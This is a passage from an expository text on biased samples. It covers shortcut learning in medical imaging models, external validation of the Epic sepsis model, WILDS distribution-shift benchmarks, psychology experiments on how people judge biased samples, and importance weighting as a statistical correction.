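The network that learned from both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test cases, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai cases and 0.733 on the NIH cases taken separately. The combined figure was higher because 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH ones. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without from the combined set, the first will usually come from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A rule can therefore rank most pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule that used only the hospital's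 pneumonia rate would have an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

Zech and colleagues built five learning sets to test whether the pneumonia networks relied on this. Each set had 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

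| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new cases from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at familiar hospitals. As the difference between the rates grew, its score rose at familiar hospitals and fell in Indiana. The experimenters changed little else, so this is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

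Training and testing at a single hospital might not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their images without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41 per cent) than in the emergency department (33 per cent).

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their learning sets often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a learning set. The positive images were 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and the negative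 images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used.

The resulting networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. For a network with a nearly perfect AUC, losing half of its advantage over guessing would lower its AUC to about 0.75. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on new images from their own sources and poorly on images from other sources. The Spanish collections still differed in the hospitals and dates they covered.

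The experimenters tested several other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network was not the cause. A positive label also meant different things in the two data sets. Published images tend to show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the experimenters counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

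They also edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. This multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the estimated odds.

Some shortcuts may also work in new hospitals. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray taken anywhere, so if COVID-19 is more common among men in both data sets, the network can use sex to help predict the disease in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that an external test may not reveal every shortcut, and that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is partly a guess, because they did not measure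 how much the shortcuts that work in both data sets contributed.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, also found that networks had high accuracy on X-rays from the sources used in training and poor accuracy on X-rays from other sources. They suspected that differences in X-ray machines and in how patients stood caused the gap. Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can each detect only one type of shortcut. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a popular public data set that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other types of shortcuts.

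### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model was in daily use when researchers found that it performed poorly, whereas the three rules above were research projects. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

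In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation with 27,697 patients and reported an AUC of 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of hospital stays. AUCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

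Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list several possible causes of the drop in performance. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Epic had also tested the model against a definition of sepsis not based on clinical criteria, so part of the drop may reflect a stricter definition of success rather than a change of patients. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

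Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, so there was no general drop this time. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

This is encouraging, but each health system had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients. The test therefore shows that a rule can do well on later patients from a place that contributed to its learning set, which is easier than doing well somewhere new. The cut-off needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases also varied: it was a score of 14 out of 100 at one hospital and 37 at another. Even at such cut-offs, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

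### How large is the usual drop?

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 removes a fifth of a rule's advantage over guessing. The table gives this fraction for several medical rules.

| Rule | AUC on familiar cases | AUC on new cases | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 42–55% |
| COVID-19 on X-rays, one institution | 0.76 | 0.67 | 35% |
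| Pneumonia on X-rays, two sources combined | 0.931 | 0.815 | 27% |
| Epic's readmission model | 0.73 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Sepsis after bleeding in the brain | 0.812 | 0.771 | 13% |

The figures for Epic's models on new cases come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 patients or visits, and five studies of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. For both models, chance explained almost none of the variation between the results, so the average drop is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

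The COVID-19 result comes from *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024). Both data sets came from the same institution, but one continued for almost a year after the other ended. The last row comes from *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2025), which concerns intensive-care patients.

The best-known failures are larger than most. In a 2022 review, Yu, Mohajer and Eng compared internal and external results for 86 deep-learning algorithms for medical images. Of the 86, 81 per cent performed worse externally. Performance fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for about half of the 86 and by at least 0.10 for about a quarter. Some loss is therefore normal in this field, but a drop as large as the first sepsis model's is unusual.

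### WILDS

Medicine is not the only field with this problem. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which the learning cases and the test cases differ in a way that occurs in practice. The tasks range from recognising animals to completing computer code. These are three of the gaps they measured with standard neural networks, with all scores out of 100:

| Task | Change of source | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
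|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise animal species in wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | New cameras in new places | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat in photographs of fields (GlobalWheat) | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |

The tumour score at the new hospital varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so underspecification affects this task too. In another WILDS task, which has no new source, a network that detected abusive online comments classified 92.2 per cent of comments correctly on average, but only 56.0 per cent in its worst group. Koh and colleagues grouped the comments by the demographic group mentioned and by whether the comment was abusive.

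Wheat grows more densely in some countries than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count. A network that learned to count wheat in Europe might therefore do worse in North America simply because the task is harder there. To rule this out, Koh and colleagues tested two networks on the same countries. One had some images from those countries in its learning set, and the other had none. The first scored almost 14 points higher, so the gap is due to the second network's lack of images from those countries and not to harder photographs.

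These scores come from networks that are now old. Goyal and colleagues, in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2022), started from a much larger network already trained on captioned web images. On the wildlife photographs, it scored about 60 with familiar cameras and 46 with new ones. Both scores were at least 13 points higher than in the original test, but the gap between them had narrowed only from 16 points to 14.

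### Accuracy on the line

The wildlife scores fit a broader pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models on familiar and shifted versions of the same task, including photos of everyday objects and two of the WILDS data sets. When they plotted each model's accuracy on familiar cases against its accuracy on shifted ones, on a suitable scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. Most models did worse on the shifted cases, but those that did better on familiar cases also did better on shifted ones.

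This is evidence against a general reading of David Hand's argument that small advantages in the learning population are unlikely to survive elsewhere. If a task follows the line, a developer can choose the model that scores best on familiar cases and expect it to be among the best in the new population, even if both scores are hard to predict. Zech and colleagues' first three networks are a small example. The network that learned from both hospitals had the largest drop in AUC in Indiana but still had the highest AUC there.

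The linear relation does not hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for the tumour images and for some artificially distorted photographs. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney and colleagues found cases in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing too narrow a range of models. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relation.

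A simple example shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose the content of an image gives the right class 80 per cent of the time everywhere, while a trace left by the camera gives it 90 per cent of the time in the learning population and 50 per cent elsewhere. A model that relies on content for half of its cases and on the trace for the other half will be right 85 per cent of the time in the learning population and 65 per cent elsewhere. If a better network raises the accuracy of content to 90 per cent, these figures rise to 90 and 70. If the original model instead relies entirely on the trace, its accuracy also rises to 90 per cent in the learning population but falls to 50 per cent elsewhere.

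Models will therefore lie on a rising line if they differ mainly in how well they read the content, and on a falling line if they differ mainly in how much they use the shortcut. Zech and colleagues' five constructed learning sets produced a falling line. The five networks ranked in exactly the opposite order in Indiana from their order at the familiar hospitals. A developer who chose the network with the best score at the familiar hospitals would have picked the worst of the five for Indiana, although the small number of pneumonia cases there makes the exact order uncertain.

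### What can cause a drop?

Field studies measure how much worse a rule does on new cases, but they often cannot show why. The new cases may be harder. Suppose a rule is wrong for 5 per cent of easy cases and 30 per cent of hard ones. If 20 per cent of cases are hard at the hospital where the rule was built, and 60 per cent are hard at a second hospital, its error is 10 per cent at the first and 20 per cent at the second. The error doubles even though the rule is as accurate as before on each kind of case, and a rule built at the second hospital might do no better.

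The mix of patients can also make a rule look better than it is. Epic's second sepsis model had its highest AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where half of all encounters lasted less than about five hours and only 2.2 per cent involved sepsis. Its lowest, 0.82, was at the University of Michigan, where patients stayed longer and 5.9 per cent of encounters involved sepsis. People who visit an emergency department briefly for a minor problem are probably easy to classify as free of sepsis, so the difference in AUC may be due more to the hospitals' patients than to how well the model works.

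The AUC stays the same if only the frequency of the disease changes, because it compares patients who have the disease with patients who don't, however many there are of each. But a larger share of the positive results will be wrong where the disease is rarer, as in the earlier screening example. In the ovarian cancer study, 43 per cent of the women in the second set of samples had cancer, and 94 per cent of the positive results were correct. If one woman in 1,000 had the disease, only 2 per cent of the women flagged by a test with the same accuracy would have it. The test would have been poor for screening the general population even if its results had been reproducible.

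Labelling standards may also differ between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, the program that labelled the X-rays counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues showed that their networks exploited differences between hospitals, but they could not separate the effects of illness, equipment and labelling in the data as collected.

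It is also hard to say how often rules fail, because the published cases are not a random sample of the rules in use. Koh and colleagues chose data sets for WILDS partly because performance on them dropped sharply. They left out data sets with realistic shifts but no large drop, such as those for recognising objects seen from cars in different places and judging the tone of product reviews from different years. Researchers may also be more likely to test a rule externally if its first results were impressive. Some of those results will have been partly luck, so the rules will tend to do worse on the next test even if the population is the same.

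Other failures may never be discovered. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without first testing them on their own patients.

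## Do people notice that their experience is a biased sample?

People rarely test the rules they have picked up from experience, so they have to notice for themselves when that experience is one-sided. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of samples!* (2000) that they usually don't. In his account, people's judgements reflect the cases they have seen, but people can't allow for how those cases reached them, so any bias in the sample passes into the judgement. He calls this weakness metacognitive myopia, meaning short-sightedness about the quality of one's own information.

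Psychologists usually explain biased judgement by a fault in memory or reasoning. For example, people tend to think murder is more common than suicide, and the standard explanation is that murders come to mind more easily. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell point out in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches* that newspapers are more likely to report a murder than a suicide. Even a reader who remembered every report equally well would make the same mistake. The two explanations are hard to separate in daily life, but an experimenter can record which cases a person saw and compare them with the person's judgement.

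### Forty coaches and a box of cards

Fiedler and Plessner (2004), in *Die Stichprobenfalle* ("The Sampling Trap"), ran an experiment of this kind with 40 coaches of team sports. Each coach imagined looking for a new footballer and received a box of 100 cards about one candidate, each describing one game by the candidate's team.

| | Team played well | Team played badly |
|---|---|---|
| Player took part | 7 games | 19 games |
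| Player was absent | 2 games | 72 games |

The coaches could look at as many cards as they liked, with a minimum of ten. They then estimated how likely the team was to play well when the player took part. The right answer was 7 out of 26, or 26.9 per cent.

Half of the coaches got a box of cards grouped by whether the player took part, and they had to draw a card to find out how the team had played. The other half got a box grouped by how the team had played, and they had to draw a card to find out whether the player had taken part. The boxes were assigned at random, and coaches in both conditions drew about 15 cards on average.

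| Average result | Cards grouped by the player's participation | Cards grouped by the team's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good games among drawn cards with the player | 26.3% | 73.1% |
| Coaches' estimate of this share for all games | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Rating of the player, from 1 to 7 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Coaches who searched by participation estimated the figure almost exactly, while those who searched by performance estimated more than twice the true figure and thought much better of the same player.

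Good games were rare, and coaches who could pick them out drew far more of them than they would have by chance. Suppose a coach takes all 9 good games and 9 of the 91 bad ones. The player took part in 7 of these good games and, on average, about 1.9 of the bad ones, so the team did well in 7 of about 8.9 games with the player, or 79 per cent. To undo the distortion, the coach would have to count each bad game about ten times, which brings the figure back to 27 per cent. This is equivalent to scaling the odds by the ratio of the sampling rates for bad and good games. In discussing a similar case, Fiedler and Plessner mistakenly scale the share instead, which here would turn 79 per cent into 8.

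*A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments* (Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1999) had already reported the same pattern with a medical problem. People searched a database to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. The right answer was 7.8 per cent. People who searched by mammogram result were accurate. Those who searched by diagnosis typically looked at every woman with cancer in the database and about as many without it. This created a label shift, as the developers of the screening test described earlier had done, and their estimates were far too high.

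In both experiments, the samples were even more distorted than the judgements. For example, the coaches' cards implied a figure of 73 per cent, but the coaches answered 64 on average. Some coaches may have corrected slightly for the bias, or people may just avoid extreme answers. We can't tell which from the averages, but either way the coaches' answers were much closer to the figure from their cards than to the true one.

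Outside the laboratory, people often have to sample by outcome. Someone who wants to know how likely a drunk driver is to crash will find records of crashes, but nobody keeps records of the drunk drivers who got home. Fiedler and Plessner expect memory to work similarly. A coach, for example, remembers the games with unusual results.

The question people are trying to answer can also bias their search. Fiedler and Elqayam (2025), in *Pragmatics*, describe an experiment in which people acted as managers and searched customer reviews of three suppliers. Two-thirds of each supplier's reviews were positive, but the database held four times as many reviews of the largest supplier as of the smallest. People asked to compare the suppliers saw mostly positive reviews, and more of them for the largest supplier, which they rated best. People asked to find the source of complaints looked for negative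 reviews, found mostly ones about the largest supplier, and rated it worst.

### An employer sees only the people it hires

The coaches could have chosen different cards, but employers, like the lenders described earlier, usually don't find out how the applicants they reject would have done. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth used this kind of selective feedback to explain why people remain confident in poor judgement.

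Suppose two managers each interview 100 applicants and hire 50. Only the first manager's interviews help predict who will succeed, but the second manager's firm trains its recruits so well that 80 per cent of all applicants would succeed there.

| | Useful interviews | Worthless interviews, good training |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 50 hired | 40 | 40 |
| Would-be successes among the 50 rejected | 20 | 40 |
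| Correct decisions out of 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Correct decisions if every rejection counts as correct | 90 | 90 |

Both managers see 40 successes and 10 failures, so the second manager cannot tell from the records that choosing by coin flip would have worked just as well.

The last row shows how confidence can grow. *Why Don't They Learn?*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were right, so many of their decisions seem correct to them. An interview can also feel informative before any results come in. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) attributes part of people's faith in informal interviews to "sensemaking", the interviewer's ability to make sense of virtually anything the candidate says.

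Sometimes an outcome is only partly hidden. A shopkeeper who runs out of stock knows that demand was at least as high as the stock, but not how much higher. Feiler, Tong and Larrick (2012), in *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, found that people rely too heavily on such cut-off figures and underestimate the true average. The bias grew when the cut-off hid more of the data.

This mistake can grow when it is repeated. Suppose daily demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 loaves, and a baker stocks 100. Sales are then 50, 100 or 100, averaging 83. If the baker takes this for average demand and stocks 83, average sales fall to 72. A baker who kept doing this would end up stocking 50 loaves, half the true average demand, and would sell out every day.

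### The hot-stove effect

The baker's stock limits what the baker can learn. People similarly limit their own learning when they avoid something after a bad experience. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot-stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 70 per cent of the time. A thousand people try it, and each keeps going back until their bad meals outnumber their good ones.

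1. On the first visit, 300 people get a bad meal. Going by their own experience, they conclude that the restaurant is always bad, and they never return. Their estimate is much too low, but they will not eat the meals that could correct it.
2. The other 700 get a good meal. Their estimate of 100 per cent is too high, but they go back, and later meals bring it down.
3. Some of these 700 have a run of bad luck and leave too. The chance that bad meals will ever outnumber good ones is 0.3/0.7, or 43 per cent, so about 429 of the thousand people eventually stop.
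4. The remaining 571 keep going and end up with an accurate estimate of 70 per cent.

Of the thousand people, 429 end up with a lasting underestimate and none with a lasting overestimate. Their final estimates average about 45 per cent, although every meal was a random draw from the same kitchen.

The bias can also arise when people keep choosing an option they think is inferior, but less often. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to this case. Someone who cuts their visits from weekly to monthly after a bad start will correct their underestimate, but more slowly than a friend who had a good start and still visits weekly will correct their overestimate.

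Denrell and March offer the effect as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change, a pattern psychologists usually attribute to personality or culture. An option with variable results is more likely to start badly than a steady one with the same average, so people who learn only from experience will abandon more of the variable options, even if they have no dislike of risk.

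Noticing the problem helps less here than it would have helped the coaches. Someone who has eaten one bad meal has no other evidence about the restaurant, so a low estimate is reasonable even if they know about the hot-stove effect. Knowing about the effect is still a reason to go back once or twice before deciding. It also matters to anyone who collects other people's opinions, because a survey of the thousand diners would make the restaurant look much worse than a count of all their meals would.

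### Learning traps

In the restaurant example, the error starts with bad luck. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) showed that people can also form a stable false belief when luck plays no part. Rich and Gureckis call this a learning trap.

People in these experiments saw cartoon bees that differed in several features, and decided whether to approach each one. Approaching a bee with a particular pair of features, such as two legs and single wings, always lost them points. Approaching any other bee earned points. When people learned the result only for bees they approached, fewer than a quarter worked out the two-feature rule. Most settled on a one-feature rule, such as avoiding every bee with two legs. Most people did find the full rule when they learned the result for every bee, including those they avoided.

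A single loss can leave a person with a wrong rule that later experience never corrects. Someone who loses points on a two-legged bee with single wings may blame the legs alone and avoid all two-legged bees from then on. If only that combination is dangerous, and each feature independently occurs in half of the bees, this person gives up a third of the safe bees. Every bee they do approach is safe, as their rule predicts. Only a safe two-legged bee could show them the mistake, and they never approach one.

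Habits of attention may make it harder to correct a rule learned from a biased sample. In *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021) gave 100 people six problems whose examples fitted two rules built from different features. Once certain features had produced short rules in several problems, people tended to use those features again. Reusing features is often sensible, but someone who has found one useful feature of a bee may stop looking at the others.

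Children seem less prone to such traps. When Liquin and Gopnik gave children and adults a task with a similar trap, the children explored more and learned the true rule better, even though they expected losses from exploring. In a further experiment, adults given the kind of evidence that children had gathered learned like children, and children given adult-like evidence learned like adults. This supports Fiedler's account, because the difference in learning came from the samples rather than from each group's ability to learn from them.

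### When people do allow for how a sample arose

Other experiments show that people can reason well about how someone chose the examples. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) reports an experiment with infants aged about 15 months. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow balls and made them squeak, then handed the infant a yellow ball. Infants were less likely to try to make the yellow ball squeak if the box held mostly yellow balls.

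This is a sensible inference. Someone who draws three balls blindly will get all blue 42 per cent of the time if three-quarters of the balls are blue, but less than 2 per cent of the time if only a quarter are. Three blue balls from a mostly yellow box therefore suggest that the experimenter picked them on purpose, perhaps because only blue balls squeak. The infants also took account of the experimenter's actions when these showed whether the choice was random or deliberate.

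Adults draw similar distinctions. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, told people about small birds that all had a certain substance in their blood. Some people learned that the researchers had looked only at small birds, and others that the researchers had looked only at animals with the substance. The second description made people less willing to conclude that other animals had it too.

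To see why they were right, suppose that half of all birds are small, and compare the rule "all birds have the substance" with "only small birds have it". If researchers pick five birds that have the substance, the chance that all five are small is 1/32 under the broad rule and 1 under the narrow rule. Finding five small birds therefore favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. If the researchers instead test only small birds, both rules predict that all five will have the substance, so the sample favours neither. The five birds are the same in both cases, so a person who ignored how they were selected would draw the same conclusion from each sample.

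*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) proposes that when people don't see an outcome, they fill in the one they expected. In the example of the manager with useful interviews, 60 of the 100 applicants would have succeeded. A manager who counted only the people hired would estimate the success rate at 80 per cent. One who expected every rejected applicant to fail, and recorded them all as failures, would estimate it at 40 per cent.

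In their experiment, people who received selective feedback made decisions about as well as people who received full feedback, and their judgements suggested that they had filled in the missing outcomes. This is evidence against a simple version of Fiedler's thesis, in which people treat the cases they observe as if they were all the cases. But people can fill in missing outcomes without noticing that their sample is biased. The manager who assumes that every rejection was right avoids overestimating the applicants, but wrongly concludes that 90 out of 100 decisions were correct.

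In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, Cao and Scheibehenne (2025) analysed data from 145 people who knew what a representative sample would look like, because charts showed them what percentage of a product's ratings had one star, two stars and so on. To estimate the average of a hidden score attached to the reviews, people could look at 10 or 20 reviews, choosing the star category each time. On some charts, the rarest category contained 1 per cent of the ratings, but people took 11 or 12 per cent of their reviews from it.

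Such a search does no harm if people then weight what they find by the percentages on the chart, but they did so only in part. Their estimates were closer to the true average than the average of the scores they had seen, but still missed it by about 9 per cent. People adjusted upward when the rare reviews were bad and downward when they were good, so a general habit of guessing high or low cannot explain the adjustments. People with 20 reviews adjusted hardly any more than people with 10.

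People prefer rare cases only in searches they control. When chance supplies the cases, a small sample often contains no rare ones. If something succeeds 90 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of people who see five random attempts will see no failure.

The infants and Hayes's participants, who succeeded, could see or read how someone else had chosen the examples, and they only had to decide whether to generalise more or less widely. The coaches, who failed, had produced the bias themselves and needed a tenfold reweighting to remove it. The people who read reviews could see the weights on the screen and partly corrected for the bias. But the coaches could also see from the box that good games were rare, so having the information is not enough unless people realise that it matters. In a learning trap, even a person who suspects a bias cannot calculate a correction, because the missing cases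 could have turned out either way. These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them suggests which conditions matter but does not isolate the effect of any one.

### Do warnings, training and simulations help?

Fiedler and Plessner asked their coaches to think about the unequal numbers of cards in the two groups and then answer again. Among coaches who had searched by performance, the average estimate fell from 63.6 to 35.0 per cent, close to the true 26.9. The other coaches hardly changed their estimate, so being asked twice does not by itself lower the answer. But for the coaches who had searched by performance, the hint amounted to a reminder that good games were rare, and they could have lowered their estimates for that reason without understanding what had gone wrong with the sample.

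Fiedler and Plessner add that similar hints worked less well in other studies. They also say that the important question is whether people who have had such a hint avoid the mistake in a new task, which their experiment did not test.

Stronger warnings have often failed. Fiedler and Elqayam report that people continued to follow a medical expert's risk estimate even after someone explained why the expert's sample made it misleading. In an experiment by Unkelbach, Fiedler and Freytag (2007), people watched television reports about the day's winning shares. They rated shares as more successful if the shares had appeared in more than one programme on the same day, even though they understood that the second report contained no new information and the experimenters reminded them not to let the repetition mislead them.

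Researchers have also looked for better training. A German project, *Metakognitive Kurzsichtigkeit überwinden* ("Overcoming Metacognitive Myopia"), ran from 2014 to 2018 and aimed to test feedback about errors, disagreement within groups, and decision aids. *Metacognitive myopia in change detection* (2020) reports a joint attempt by ten researchers to correct a related mistake. People often confuse a change in a proportion with a change in the number of cases. If a symbol appears 8 times out of 10 and then 14 times out of 20, its share has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent, but many people think it has risen. The confusion persisted after people received feedback on their answers and a full explanation of the mistake.

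Simulated experience has worked better on some problems. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011), people answered probability problems much more accurately when they could run a simulation repeatedly and watch the results than when they only read a description. This fits Fiedler's thesis, since a simulation gives people a sample to judge, and people judge samples well. A simulation would have helped the coaches if it had drawn games at random from those in which the player took part. But whoever writes the simulation has to know how to draw the cases properly, so an employer could not use one to find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

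The larger improvements in these experiments came from giving people a different sample. Coaches were accurate when they searched by participation, and most people found the rule about the bees when they saw every result. People caught in a learning trap are also more likely to escape after watching which bees another person approaches, even if they don't see the results. This works less well if the other person also follows a poor rule. An employer could get some of the missing evidence by hiring a few applicants the interviewer would have rejected. Some of them will do badly, and the firm has to pay for that before it learns anything about its interviews.

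## Can a biased sample be corrected when the source of the bias is known?

Fiedler and Plessner's coaches could have corrected their estimates by counting each bad game about ten times. Statisticians use the same idea to correct records that someone else has filtered.

### Importance weighting

Let P be the distribution behind the learning set and Q the distribution behind the target population, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of features x under each. Importance weighting multiplies each case's contribution by q(x)/p(x), so a kind of case that is twice as common under Q as under P counts double.

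To see why this works, let e(x) be the probability that a rule is wrong about a case with features x. In covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both populations. The average weighted error under P is then

Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × e(x) = Σ q(x) × e(x) = target error,

where the sum runs over all possible x. For a rule fixed in advance, the weighted in-sample error is therefore an unbiased estimate of target error.

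Suppose a learning set contains 80 young people and 20 old people, while the target population is evenly split.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the learning set | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Errors in the learning set | 4 of 80 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Weighted errors | 2.5 | 15 |

The rule's unweighted error is 10 per cent. Its weighted error is 17.5 per cent, the same as it would have in a population split evenly between the two groups.

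The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 20 people now account for half of it. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the 100 weighted cases give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones. If only two of the 100 people were old, each would have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be about 8.

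*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses the compromise of raising every weight to a power below 1. Using the square roots of the weights in the example gives an estimated error of 13.3 per cent and an effective sample size of 90. The estimate is steadier, but it no longer describes the target population.

With many features, the analyst rarely knows p(x) and q(x) but can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to distinguish learning cases from unlabelled target cases. If the analyst trains it on equal numbers of each, and it gives a case an 80 per cent chance of coming from the target population, the case gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

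Weights can also help build a rule by making the errors that matter most in the target population count most in training. This matters when no available rule fits everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. If the right rule is among the candidates, unweighted fitting will find it with enough cases, and Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the unweighted estimate is then better in large samples.

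### Kinds of case that never enter the sample

Every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of entering the learning set, a condition called overlap. If the learning set in the example had contained no old people, the analyst would have had none to weight and would have seen only the 5 per cent error among the young.

Overlap can fail on a large scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on lending decisions, counts 390,644 applications to the US lender LendingClub in 2012, of which 180,903 had credit scores below 660. None of those applicants received a loan, so we can only guess how they would have repaid by extrapolating from people with better scores.

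The two sets of records also measured some features differently. The lender sometimes reduced the loan amount before approving it, so the records of approved loans could show less than the applicant had asked for, while those of rejected applicants showed the full request. A classifier trained to estimate weights could use this difference in record-keeping as if it were a difference between applicants.

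Sometimes several filtered samples together cover the population. Suppose one survey randomly samples people under 50 and another randomly samples people aged 40 and over. People in their forties make up a quarter of the first survey and half of the second, so the population has twice as many people under 50 as people aged 40 and over. Therefore 60 per cent of the population is under 40, 20 per cent is in its forties and 20 per cent is older. The method of Laforgue and Clémençon relies on overlaps of this kind. If the first survey had sampled only people under 40, the two surveys would still have covered everyone, but they would not have shown how large each group was.

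### Reasons for inclusion that nobody recorded

Importance weighting by features also requires that inclusion in the learning set depend only on features the analyst has recorded. Suppose old people about whom the rule is wrong were half as likely to be included as other old people. A 30 per cent error rate among old people in the learning set would then correspond to 46 per cent among old people in the population. The target error would be 25.6 per cent, but the weighted estimate would still be 17.5 per cent, and the analyst could not detect the difference from the records.

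If inclusion depends only on recorded features, statisticians call the absent outcomes "missing at random". If inclusion also depends on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome, the absent outcomes are "missing not at random". The analyst then has to model the selection process explicitly, according to *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026).

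It is hard to tell from the records which case applies. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of lending, gives the example of a bank employee who rejects an applicant with a good credit score because of a court judgment over a debt. If the data set doesn't include court judgments, the approved applicants will look like the rejected ones in the data but be more likely to repay.

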